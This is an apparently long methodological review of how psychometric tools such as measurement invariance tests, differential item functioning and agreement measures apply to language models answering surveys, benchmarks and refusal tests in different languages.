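A factor model needs a hypothesis about which items belong together. Libovický's self-correlation distance does not. It takes the table of correlations between all pairs of items in each of two data sets and measures how far apart the tables are:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences between matching correlations)

Suppose three statements correlate at −0.6, 0.5 and −0.4 in English and at −0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 in Spanish. Each correlation appears twice in its table, so the distance is

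√(2 × (0.1² + 0.2² + 0²)) = 0.32

Libovický applied the measure to four small models and 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey. The populations of different countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart, while the models were between 1.17 and 2.13 from the American respondents. The published distances must be on a reduced scale, because with 143 questions sampling error alone would produce larger numbers, but they can still be compared with one another. Models with average answers close to the Americans' did not necessarily have similar correlations between answers. With one way of prompting, Mistral came closer to the American averages than any other model, but its distance on the measure was still 1.62.

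Part of this gap may come from the number of runs. Libovický recommends dozens of them. With 50 runs, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 1/√50 = 0.14, compared with 0.02 for the survey's 2,596 Americans. A random sample of 50 Americans would also show some gap from the full sample.

Libovický compared models with people, but a researcher could use the same measure to compare a model's English and Spanish answers. The noise floor would be the distance between two equally large sets of runs in one language. Even if the distance between English and Spanish were no larger than that, the intercepts could still differ, because they don't affect correlations.

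### Personas that pass an invariance test

Simulated people have passed invariance tests between men and women. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini answer four questionnaires, each as about 300 British people described by age, gender and, in three of the studies, ethnicity, and then compared the simulated men with the simulated women.

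| Questionnaire | Configural CFI | Metric CFI | Scalar CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of climate change | 0.827 | 0.82 | 0.640 |
| Confidence with technology | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.932 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

The last two questionnaires pass at every level. CFI can rise slightly under stricter constraints because it adjusts for the number of parameters. The technology questionnaire passes the metric step, but its CFI drops by 0.021 at the scalar step, more than Chen's rule allows. The climate questionnaire already fits poorly at the configural level.

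Passing the invariance tests is weaker evidence here than it seems, because the same model produced all the answers, from prompts that differed systematically only in the word for the person's gender. If that word hardly affects the answers, the simulated men and women are like two random halves of one sample, which have the same loadings and intercepts apart from chance, whatever the questionnaire measures. In that case, only the configural step is a real test. Even that step was easier to pass for the two AI questionnaires, because the researchers had chosen their items by factor analysis of simulated answers.

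Passing an invariance test also doesn't mean that the individual scores are right. For the technology questionnaire, each simulated person had the same age and gender as a real respondent, but the simulated and real scores on matching subscales correlated at only 0.20 to 0.34. Age and gender are weak predictors of confidence with computers, so the model could hardly have done much better. Cipriani and colleagues report a more basic objection, that it is a "category error" to treat random variation in one model's output as differences between people.

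Passing an invariance test between English and Spanish would be more informative, because the whole prompt changes, not just one word. It would suggest that the model uses the items in the same way to portray a range of people in both languages. The model's own answers, without a persona, could still differ between the languages.

### The same models answer in both languages

The multigroup models used in human surveys assume that the groups are independent, as when one sample comes from Germany and another from Japan. When the same 25 language models answer in English and Spanish, a model that scores high in one language will probably score high in the other. Treating the two sets of answers as independent then gives the wrong standard errors.

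Suppose the models' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each language and correlate at 0.8 between languages. If the groups were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

0.5 × √(2/25) = 0.14

The correct figure takes the correlation into account:

0.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)/25) = 0.06

A gap of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero when the standard error is calculated correctly, but the wrong calculation makes the gap look like chance. The usual chi-square tests of invariance are also unreliable when the groups are dependent.

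Researchers who question the same people several times also face this problem, and they use repeated-measures invariance models. With five items in two languages, such a model analyzes each respondent's ten answers together. It has one latent variable for support in English and another for support in Spanish, and lets the two correlate. It also lets each item's errors correlate across languages, since a language model may respond negatively to the phrase "income differences" in both languages for reasons unrelated to redistribution. The researcher first constrains the loadings to be equal across languages, then the intercepts, as in a multigroup test. This takes a lot of data, since even with five items the configural version has 36 parameters, more than the number of language models in the example.

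Personas need the same treatment if one model plays each of them in both languages. Separate runs of a single model don't, because the seventh English run isn't paired with the seventh Spanish one. In a study with many runs of many models, answers vary both between models and between runs of the same model, so the study needs a two-level analysis. *Slider versus Likert scales* uses this kind of analysis for people who report on themselves repeatedly in daily life. It tests whether two answer formats measure the same thing, separately for differences between people and for changes within each person.

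With human respondents, researchers often test invariance over time and between languages in the same study. *Development and validation of the housing instability scale* tested both for a questionnaire about insecure housing. Between the English and Spanish versions, requiring equal loadings and then equal thresholds changed CFI by only 0.001, although chi-square rose significantly at the second step. The comparison over time followed the same respondents, but the comparison between languages grouped people by the version they had received, so it could also reflect differences between the people in each group.

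### Bilingual respondents

Studies of bilingual people avoid that problem, because the researcher can choose which language each person answers in. Fong, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *The English and Chinese language versions of the Short Form*, recruited 1,013 bilingual adults on a university campus in Hong Kong and randomly gave each a 12-item health questionnaire in English or Chinese, so the two groups should have been equally healthy. The loadings were similar enough to pass, but requiring equal intercepts lowered CFI by 0.04, and the researchers had to let four of the twelve differ between languages. Social functioning averaged 81.0 out of 100 in Chinese and 70.6 in English, but the overall mental health score was 42.8 in both because some other differences went the opposite way.

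Random assignment can also expose a bias that all the items share, which an ordinary multigroup model can miss. If bilingual people are randomly assigned a language, the researcher can assume that the latent means are equal and treat any remaining difference between the languages as bias. But this assumes that answering in another language doesn't change a person's attitude, and a researcher studying a language model wants to find out whether the model's attitudes change with the language.

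The assumption is doubtful even for people. *Hablo Inglés y Español* (Rodríguez-Arauz, Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues, 2017) reviews an earlier experiment in which Spanish–English bilinguals of Mexican descent completed a personality questionnaire in both languages. They scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness in English. Americans also scored higher than Mexicans on these traits, so the bilinguals' answers shifted towards those of the culture whose language they were using.

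The effect also appears outside rating scales. Rodríguez-Arauz and colleagues asked 193 Mexican-American bilinguals to describe their personality for 15 minutes in one language and, about a week later, in the other. One student wrote about learning and good grades in English, and about being a faithful daughter, girlfriend and friend in Spanish. Across the group, themes typical of American culture were more prominent in English and themes typical of Mexican culture in Spanish. *Cultural Experience Influences Multisensory Emotion Perception in Bilinguals* describes a study in which Greek–English bilinguals felt concern for a character when they heard a story in Greek but indifference when they heard it in English.

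Psychologists explain this as cultural frame switching, the idea that a language brings to mind the culture that goes with it. On this view the shift is real, and correcting it as bias would remove something true about the respondent. But there are other explanations. The lower agreeableness scores in Spanish were odd, because Mexican culture puts great value on being kind and polite. The researchers who ran the experiment suggested that Spanish also activates a norm of modesty, so people rate themselves lower without being less agreeable. *Inside the kaleidoscope* discusses the age at which people learn each language and how well they speak it. A first language tends to evoke stronger emotions and memories, and some bilinguals find undesirable behaviour such as lying easier in a language they learned later.

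Similar explanations are possible for a language model, which may also handle Spanish less well if it saw less of it in training. The gap between the two sets of answers isn't necessarily a measurement error just because one model gave both.

### No invariance test with language as the group

Nobody seems to have fitted configural, metric and scalar models to language models' answers with language as the group, at least in the preprint literature. The nearest studies compare scores. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) gave GPT-3 a personality questionnaire in nine languages and found significant but weak differences between languages on all five traits. Its analysis of variance compares average scores and assumes that the questionnaire works the same way in every language.

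Xie and colleagues measured how far scores in other languages differed from the English scores, as a percentage of the maximum score. Extraversion, for example, was 8.2 percent higher on average in Russian. Contreras cites their study as evidence of non-invariance between translations, but a difference in scores could equally be impact, a real difference in the trait being measured.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, come closer by comparing the same personas in two languages. They used 37 models to simulate real Lithuanian employees answering 68 questions about their work. The simulated answers in Lithuanian and English differed by an average of 0.26 points per item and correlated at 0.889. A constant shift would not affect the correlation, and neither figure distinguishes a change in the persona's attitude from a translation effect or a different use of the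 scale. The study also gives a reason to check the factor structure before comparing languages. On a work engagement questionnaire, the loadings for 10 of the 37 models resembled the human loadings no more than would be expected if the items were shuffled.

Sample size is another obstacle. Fong and colleagues aimed for 500 people per language because a simulation study had found that an invariance test with 400 people per group had a 50 to 100 percent chance of detecting a violation. Their figure is for independent groups, so it is only a rough guide when the same respondents answer twice. Still, samples of 25 or 50 models look too small for all but very short scales. A researcher could easily generate 400 personas, but would then be testing how one model portrays other people.

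## Item-level tests of language models on translated benchmarks

Researchers have tested language models' skills for differential item functioning (DIF) between languages, but nobody seems to have run a full invariance test on their opinions. Skills are easier to test because public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) come with an answer key, and models differ widely in how many questions they get right, which gives the statistical methods the variation they need.

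In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard report what they believe is the first systematic study of this kind. They used two benchmarks translated from English. MGSM consists of 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. Global MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, from which they took 400 questions in seven languages. They gave MGSM to 102 models and Global MMLU to 103, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The models came from Hugging Face's now-archived Open LLM Leaderboard.

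The researchers fitted a Rasch model separately in each language, so the zero point of the difficulty scale could differ between languages. To align the scales, they ranked the items by difficulty in every language and used the quarter whose ranks varied least as anchors. For MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test. For example, if the anchors are 0.5 logits harder on the Spanish scale than on the English one, an item with a difficulty of 0.2 in English and 1.9 in Spanish has shifted by 1.9 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.2 logits.

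| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF against English | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Lowest and highest language | 34% and 63% | 21% and 69% |
| Average absolute shift | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

Swahili accounts for much of the MMLU figure, with significant DIF in 69 percent of the tested items, compared with an average of 24 percent for the other five languages. The percentages exclude the anchor items. If the 63 MGSM anchors are all free of DIF, about 36 percent of the benchmark's items have DIF in the average language.

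### How large the shifts are

The effect of a shift depends on how likely the model was to answer correctly in English:

| Chance in English | If the item is 1.14 logits harder | If it is 1.50 logits harder |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 18% |
| 80% | 56% | 47% |
| 95% | 86% | 81% |

Dhar and colleagues put the average change at about 22 percentage points for a model that starts with a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and at 38 points for the items with significant DIF. The 22-point average is smaller than the drops in the table because a few very large shifts raise the average in logits, but no shift can change a 50 percent chance by more than 50 points.

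These shifts are roughly three to four times the average DIF between national versions of PISA and PIRLS. Part of the difference is noise, since item difficulties estimated from about a hundred models are much less precise than those estimated from thousands of pupils. If half of 102 equally able models solve an item, the standard error of its difficulty is 1/√(102 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.20 logits. If all but two solve it, the standard error rises to 0.71, and chance alone would then produce an average apparent shift of 0.8 logits, assuming independent errors in the two languages. Noise may also explain why MMLU has larger shifts than MGSM but fewer significant ones.

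Discrimination changed far more between languages than difficulty did. On both benchmarks, the difficulty rankings in two languages correlated at about 0.5 on average, but the discrimination rankings correlated at only 0.1. Imprecise estimates can't explain most of this gap, because within one language, discrimination estimates for the MGSM items from two separate halves of the models correlated at 0.61.

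In a factor model, such changes in discrimination would violate metric invariance. They also left the researchers without anchors for discrimination, so the DIF test covered only difficulty. The true share of items with some form of DIF could therefore be higher than the share in the table.

### What the anchors allow

Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from particular items and not from the language as a whole. Their data support an item-level effect but can't rule out a language-wide one, because the procedure removes any shift the anchors share. They concede in an appendix that matching on ability is "ill-defined here", since the language affects how well models perform.

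Stable difficulty rankings are also a weak reason to trust an anchor. The rankings of MMLU questions agreed better across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects. Yet the DIF test flagged 45 percent of the items in science, technology and mathematics, the largest share of any subject, and only 24 percent in the humanities. This may be because an item's difficulty can change a lot without changing its rank if the items around it are far apart in difficulty.

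The same anchors must also work for every language. Four of the seven MMLU languages are European, so an item that keeps its rank in those four can qualify as an anchor even if its rank changes in Swahili. The researchers used the same answers to choose the anchors and to test the other items, so items whose ranks varied by chance were more likely to be among those tested. This makes DIF look somewhat more common than it is.

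Because the same models answered in every language, a formula for independent groups can overstate the standard error of a shift. Similarities between models can make the formula understate it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or a basic design.

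Such similarities can shrink a sample drastically. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent ones. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

If the errors of 102 models had an average correlation of only 0.05, the models would count as about 17 independent ones. The loss is smaller for a differential item functioning (DIF) test, because mistakes that related models make in both languages cancel out. But related models may also misread the same question only in its Spanish version, and that shared error remains in the comparison.

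### Mistakes in the questions and the marking

Some of the DIF in MGSM probably comes from the benchmark itself. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in its professional translations. The German version of one problem asks how many girls are in the scouts, while the English asks how many are not. Another German problem tells the reader to round prices up instead of to the nearest dollar. A model that reads German perfectly will get these problems wrong.

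Marking errors can also cause DIF because, like bad translations, they affect some items and not others. French writers often separate thousands with a point instead of a comma, so 2,000 becomes 2.000. The marking program that Peter and colleagues first used read 2.000 as 2. It also deleted commas, which French uses for decimals, so a price written as 18,00 became 1800.

In their tests, GPT-5 initially scored 97.6 percent in English and 80.0 percent in French. Reading the numbers properly raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4 points. On the corrected benchmark, the gap between English and French was 1.2 points. Smaller models still had real gaps between languages. Gemma 3 12B, which is in the size range that Dhar and colleagues studied, scored 97.2 percent in English and 85.2 percent in Swahili.

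The correction method is biased towards finding small gaps between languages. Peter and colleagues looked for translated questions that most strong models failed, had a model retranslate them, and repeated this or reworded the original until models could solve them. This fixes mistranslations, but it can also remove questions that are correctly translated but harder for models in that language. Even so, the errors they list are clear enough that not all of the DIF in MGSM should be attributed to the models. Dhar and colleagues used a different marking program, so their results may not contain the same number-format errors.

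Repeating the DIF test on the corrected questions would show how much DIF remains for small models. It wouldn't work for the strongest models, which now solve nearly every problem in every language. If all respondents get an item right, its difficulty has no finite estimate.

### A separate term for each item in each language

Refusals have no answer key in the ordinary sense, but researchers can score them in a similar way. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave models 315 harmful requests in ten languages and counted a refusal as the right answer. Instead of fitting each language separately, they used one model for all ten:

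P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)])

Here a is the item's discrimination, θ is the model's general tendency to refuse, and b is how hard the request is to refuse in English. The other three terms are zero in English and describe what changes in another language. δ is the change in one model's tendency to refuse, γ is the change in difficulty that applies to all items, and τ is the extra change for one item, which is the DIF.

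If a request has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, a model with a tendency of 2 refuses it 88 percent of the time in English. If δ is −0.2, γ is 0.3 and τ is 1 in Swahili, the sum in the brackets falls from 2 to 0.5 and the model refuses 62 percent of the time. Lowering γ to zero and every model's δ by 0.3 would give exactly the same probabilities, so the answers alone don't show whether the language makes requests harder to refuse or the models are less inclined to refuse in it. Raising γ and lowering every τ by the same amount would also leave the probabilities unchanged.

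Zhang and colleagues separated γ from τ with 40 anchor items. Ordinary purification had left them with no anchors, because few items were fair in all ten languages, so they chose the items with the smallest differences from English according to Lord's chi-square. They gave the anchors a prior that kept τ very close to zero. For the other items, they used a prior that pulls small values of τ towards zero but barely changes large ones, so they also assumed that most items barely shift.

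The researchers then compared the anchors with the other candidate items using detectors that don't depend on an item response model. In the logistic regression, the anchors had non-uniform DIF in an average of 3.0 of nine languages, against 5.6 for the other items. But the median increase in R² was 0.056 for the anchors, only slightly below the 0.063 for the other items and well above the 0.035 that Gierl and colleagues treat as negligible. Mantel-Haenszel gave no estimate for about a third of the item-language combinations. Where it did, the anchors looked worse than the other items, which the researchers attribute to the method's instability in these data. The anchors are better than average on most measures, but they still show some DIF.

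The researchers also simulated data in which they knew which items were fair, and counted how many of the 40 chosen anchors had DIF:

| Items with DIF | Shifts in both directions equally | All shifts in one direction | Shifts as estimated from the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

When half the items shift in the same direction, this method yields worse anchors than random selection. Translation could easily shift most items one way, for instance if translators tend to choose milder words than those in the original. The last column is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers took its shifts from their own results, which already depend on the anchors.

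Zhang and colleagues left out all the models of one developer and predicted their answers from the rest. Including τ improved the predictions for each of the five developers, so the item-specific shifts are partly common to models from different companies. However, the size of the shifts depends on the choice of English as the reference language. With another reference language, only about 55 of the 100 largest shifts stayed in the top 100.

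### What one percent means

Automatic quality scores for each translation correlated with τ at about −0.10, so they explain about 1 percent of its variance. Zhang and colleagues call translation quality a minor factor except for severe errors, which is a stronger conclusion than this correlation supports.

The quality scores are poor measures. They correlated with native speakers' ratings at 0.29 in Bengali and only 0.09 in Chinese, and noise in a measure weakens its correlation with other variables. Serious errors were also rare. Native speakers of three languages rated 945 translations and judged 40 of them poor or unintelligible. The average τ was 0.58 for the poor translations and 0.13 for the good ones, but such a small share of items can't explain much of the variance across thousands, even if translation is the only reason they function differently across languages.

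Even a fluent and faithful translation can shift an item. Native speakers looked at 30 translations that they had rated as perfect but that had extreme values of τ. In 12 of them, they saw a possible cultural or conceptual reason, such as a reference to an American institution. The 1 percent is therefore only the share that these quality scores explain, and is a poor estimate of how much of the DIF comes from putting the items into another language.

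As in MGSM, the marking may be unreliable. Another language model, GPT-5.2, decided which answers were refusals. It agreed well with human evaluators overall, but GPT-5.2 and two other models disagreed on 18 percent of the answers to the items with the largest shifts, compared with 10 percent of the answers to the other items.

### Sixteen models counted as 61

Zhang and colleagues report results for 61 "model configurations", which are 16 base models from five developers, most of them run under four sampling settings that vary how random the answers are. Two settings of the same base model differed in their estimated tendency to refuse by 0.044 on average. Different base models differed by 0.465, even when the researchers compared only those that refused almost equally often overall. Treating the 61 configurations as independent can therefore give standard errors about half as large as they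 should be, since √(61/16) is 1.95.

The researchers repeated the analysis with only one setting per base model, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This answers the concern that the extra settings had distorted the results, but it doesn't make the sample larger. Different settings of the same model are near-copies that add almost no information, so removing them should change little, and 16 other models might still give different item shifts. Running 16 models at 25 temperatures each would produce the 400 respondents that some invariance tests require, but those respondents would still represent only 16 models.

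Repeated runs reduce the noise in each model's answers. In a simulation with a single underlying factor, that factor explained 24 percent of the variance when each model answered once, 73 percent with ten runs and more than 85 percent with thirty.

### Prompt formats as groups

Every language version also has a format, such as the order of the answer options, and changing the format can change item difficulty even within one language. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, treats formats the way DIF researchers treat groups of people. Its method, PrismEval, estimates how much each prompt feature changes a model's overall performance, and then how much it changes the difficulty of each task beyond that overall effect. The data come from five open-weight models under 6,005 prompt configurations.

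The models' scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive than others. Only a small set of tasks had their own unusual shifts in difficulty, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in those tasks. These shifts seem milder than the DIF in translated benchmarks, but the studies used different models, tasks and criteria, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Five models are also too few to represent models in general, even with many prompts.

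PrismEval has the same problem as the tests of languages, because a new format can make a task harder and also make the model less capable. The dissertation treats this as a main difference from human testing, where the groups are fixed. PrismEval still suggests a useful comparison for translated items. If reordering the options in English typically shifts an item by 0.6 logits, a shift of 0.5 between one English and one Spanish version is no evidence that the language matters. A researcher who uses several formats in each language can measure how much format alone shifts each item.

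The dissertation's method could also avoid the problem that Zhang and colleagues had with purification. Wallin and Huang explain that a penalised method can select an item's shifts for all groups together or for each group separately. The dissertation's penalty combines the two approaches, so it can classify an item as fair in eight languages and biased in the ninth. In simulations, it detected small shifts in individual groups that the standard penalty missed.

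### What must change for questions about values

DIF in a maths item is a nuisance, because it doesn't reflect a different belief about arithmetic, but an item-specific shift on an attitude scale can be a real difference in the model's opinion. For example, a model could support redistribution equally in English and Spanish but be more opposed to a wealth tax in Spanish, perhaps because its training data covers the one that Spain levies. The wealth tax item would then have a large τ even if the translation were flawless.

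Studies of skills can treat a language-wide shift as a difference in ability and still learn which questions to retranslate. In studies of values, the researcher wants to measure that shift, so the anchor items must have the same difficulty in each language, not just the same rank. For some mathematics items, there is independent reason to expect equal difficulty, since 7 × 8 should be no harder in Spanish than in English. For a political statement, the evidence has to come from outside the models' answers, for example from bilingual people who respond to both versions in the same way.

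Models may also differ too little in their values. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe a narrow range of answers as the most common failure of simulated survey respondents. In their search for anchors, Zhang and colleagues excluded requests that models refused more than 95 percent of the time, because such items carry little information. A statement that nearly every model accepts is just as uninformative. The statements that do divide the models must also reflect one latent variable. For refusals, the first factor was 7.4 times as strong as the second in the main dataset but only 3.3 times as strong in another, just above the usual minimum of 3. A questionnaire that mixes economic and social issues would probably need at least two latent variables.

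Finally, ratings need a different statistical model. Zhang and colleagues reduced their graded scores to safe or unsafe, which lost little information because most answers were at the extremes. Doing the same to ratings of agreement would discard the difference between a 3 and a 4, as in the income example. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) notes that most penalised DIF methods focus on items with two possible answers and often look only for uniform DIF. Since discrimination varied so much between languages on the skill benchmarks, a test of values should look for non-uniform DIF too. On a five-point scale, that means estimating four thresholds and a discrimination for each item in each language, rather than only a difficulty as in the Rasch model.

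## Studies that compare factual answers across languages

Most researchers who compare factual answers across languages ask a model the same questions in several languages and count how often the answers match, rather than fitting item models like those used for DIF tests on translated benchmarks. The count depends heavily on the model's accuracy, its confidence, and which matches the researchers include.

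### Agreement rate, overlap and RankC

The agreement rate is the share of items on which a model gives the same answer in two languages. It counts a shared mistake as a match, which makes sense in a study of beliefs, since a model can hold the same false belief in both languages. Researchers who care about reliability often use the overlap of correct answers instead:

overlap = items right in both languages / items right in at least one

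*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a one-way measure. It takes the claims a model judges correctly in English and calculates the share that the model also judges correctly in the other language.

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, introduced RankC, which compares whole rankings. The researchers give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "Steve Jobs worked for", and rank a fixed list of candidate answers by the model's probability for each. P@j is the share of the top j candidates in one language that are also among the top j in the other. With N candidates, the score for one item is

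RankC = w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + w_N × P@N

where w_j = e^(N−j) / (e^(N−1) + e^(N−2) + … + 1)

The score for two languages is the average over all items. With three candidates, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose the model ranks Apple, Google, Nintendo in English and Apple, Nintendo, Google in Spanish. The rankings share their first choice, one of their top two and all of their top three, so the score is

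0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 0.5 + 0.090 × 1 = 0.88

If the Spanish ranking were Google, Apple, Nintendo, the score would be only 0.33.

Two random rankings score 0.38 on average with four candidates and 0.16 with ten. Qi and colleagues tested 6,792 items in 17 languages, with about ten candidates per item. The language model BLOOM-3b averaged 0.25, not far above the roughly 0.16 expected by chance. Among BLOOM models, a fivefold increase in size raised the score by only 0.02.

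### How accuracy limits agreement

Qi and colleagues present RankC as independent of accuracy. It does not use an answer key, but accuracy still constrains it, because two correct answers to the same question always match. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of four-option questions right in English and 60 percent in Spanish:

| | Least possible overlap | Independent errors | Greatest possible overlap |
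|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 50% | 54% | 60% |
| Right in both, as a share of items right in either | 50% | 56% | 67% |
| Right in Spanish, as a share of items right in English | 56% | 60% | 67% |
| Same answer, right or wrong | 50% | 55% | 60–70% |

If a model answers 90 percent of the items correctly in English and 60 percent in Spanish, it can be right in both languages on at most 60 percent of them. It must be right in both on at least 50 percent, because the errors affect at most 10 + 40 = 50 percent of the items. The agreement rate can't exceed 70 percent, because the model is right in English and wrong in Spanish on at least 30 percent of the items. A model that is 95 percent accurate in both languages must give the same answer in both on at least 90 percent.

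Corrections for chance compare the observed agreement with what unrelated answers would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's kappa removes the effect of some answering habits by calculating the expected agreement from how often the model chooses each option in each language. A model that calls 90 percent of statements false in both languages, regardless of their content, agrees with itself 82 percent of the time but has a kappa of zero. *SWORD* (2026) tested models on true statements and distorted versions of them, and the Qwen3 models seemed more stable across languages on the distorted ones. The paper attributes this to their bias towards answering "false", which is correct for every distorted statement.

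Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, use a measure called κ_p that corrects for accuracy as well. If a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies in the two languages, the expected agreement is

a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (number of options − 1)

With four options and 95 percent accuracy in both languages, the agreement expected by chance is 90 percent, so an observed agreement of 92 percent gives a corrected score of only 0.17. With 50 percent accuracy in both, the expected agreement is 33 percent, and an observed agreement of 60 percent gives a score of 0.40. The less accurate model gives the same answer in both languages less often, but its agreement is stronger evidence that its answers in the two languages are related.

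The corrected score still has a ceiling, which is 0.33 when the accuracies are 90 and 60 percent. κ_p can also be misleading as a measure of belief because it uses the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.55 and each of the three wrong ones 0.15, on every item and in both languages. The observed and expected agreement are both 0.37, so κ_p is zero even though the model has the same disposition in each language.

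Mishra and colleagues tested eight models on Global MMLU in 20 languages and found that κ_p rose with model size, unlike RankC in the BLOOM models. Larger models' greater confidence could explain part of the rise, though the study reports the same trend with Cohen's kappa. For most models, answers in different languages were more similar to each other than to other models' answers in the same language. Items that are hard for every model would raise both kinds of similarity, so item difficulty can't easily explain that difference. It could come from knowledge shared across languages or from a response bias that a model has in every language, such as a preference for one answer position.

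Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, show how to separate a gain in consistency from a gain in accuracy. They sorted pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither was right, and used the Mantel-Haenszel test to compare two ways of prompting within each group. When models answered directly in the language of the question, 49.8 percent of the pairs matched. When models worked through each question in a fixed set of languages and took a majority vote, 74.1 percent matched. The rise in accuracy alone would have produced 68.1 percent, about three quarters of the improvement. The other six points are hard to interpret because the vote uses the same set of languages whichever language the user writes in, which makes the final answers more alike.

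### Not knowing a fact and believing something else

A model that gives the right year in English and a wrong one in Spanish may be unsure in Spanish, or it may consistently favour a different year. These invented sets of ten runs show the difference:

| | Answers in ten runs |
|---|---|
| English | 1992 nine times, 1990 once |
| Spanish, unsure | 1992 four times, 1988 twice, 1995 twice, 1979 once, 2001 once |
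| Spanish, contrary belief | 1986 nine times, 1992 once |

With one run per language, the unsure model would match its English answer 36 percent of the time and the model with a contrary belief 9 percent of the time, so a single mismatch can't distinguish them. The most common answer across ten runs does distinguish them, since only the unsure model's would still be 1992.

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that most errors are noise around the same answer across languages. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly on ECLeKTic, a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of its twelve languages. They asked each question ten times in the article's language and ten times in each of the others. As they averaged more answers, the difference between the original language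 and the others shrank. They estimate that about 90 percent of the ECLeKTic questions fit this pattern of noise, as do 95 percent of the questions in a multiple-choice test that mixed languages.

These percentages are probably too high. For ECLeKTic, the researchers converted answers into numerical representations of their meaning, averaged these over all eleven other languages, and compared the average with the original. A stable mistake in Hebrew alone would have little effect on that average. They also counted a question as noise if the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in wording, which doesn't show that there is no difference.

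Running a model only once at temperature zero, where it gives nearly the same answer every time, can make an uncertain answer look like a firm false belief. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. It answered 1986 in every run at temperature zero. At the default temperature, its answers averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4. The correct year is 1992.

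*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) samples ten answers at each of two temperatures, varies the wording, and compares the distributions of answers between languages. This separates uncertainty from a stable difference between languages better than a single run can. However, a distance between two languages' distributions matters only if it exceeds the variation expected within one language.

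Some model errors are stable across repetitions, at least in reading comprehension. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) asked people and three models questions about short scenarios in twelve languages. Grok-3 was right 59 percent of the time in Japanese, but its answers varied less between repetitions than people's did, so more runs would mostly have repeated its mistakes.

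The design separates the sources of variation unusually well because the statistical model includes a difficulty for each item, an effect for each combination of respondent type and language, and a term for each person or run. The human answers help rule out the possibility that translation made the questions harder overall. People were right 94 to 98 percent of the time in every language and did best in Japanese, while GPT-4o ranged from 94 percent in Spanish to 59 percent in Japanese, with 82 percent in English. However, the statistical model has no term for a single item that is unusually hard for language models in one language, so a few such items could contribute to what appears as a language-wide effect.

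A model may also answer wrongly even though it could reach the right answer in another way. Diskind and colleagues asked a model in Italian where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had studied law. It named the University of Buenos Aires when told to work through English, but when it could choose the language, it switched to Spanish and correctly named La Plata.

The newest commercial models in these studies date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. Piratla and colleagues tested whether models answered ECLeKTic questions correctly both in the original language and in another one. GPT-5 did so for 50.9 percent of the question-language combinations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 51.3 percent. Adding five translations of the question to the prompt raised these figures to 54.8 and 55.6 percent. The scores are low partly because the questions are obscure,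 and models also lose points for facts they don't know in any language. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, found that even for the best models, fewer than half of the correctly answered questions overlapped between languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared 30 models in six languages and found that even several with more than 20 billion parameters did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

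### PolyFact and training for consistency

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, built one of the larger collections of parallel factual questions, with 58,807 facts in twelve languages. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones of the same type, all taken from the database Wikidata. The researchers tested two models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2, which learned mostly from English text, and the more multilingual Qwen-2.5.

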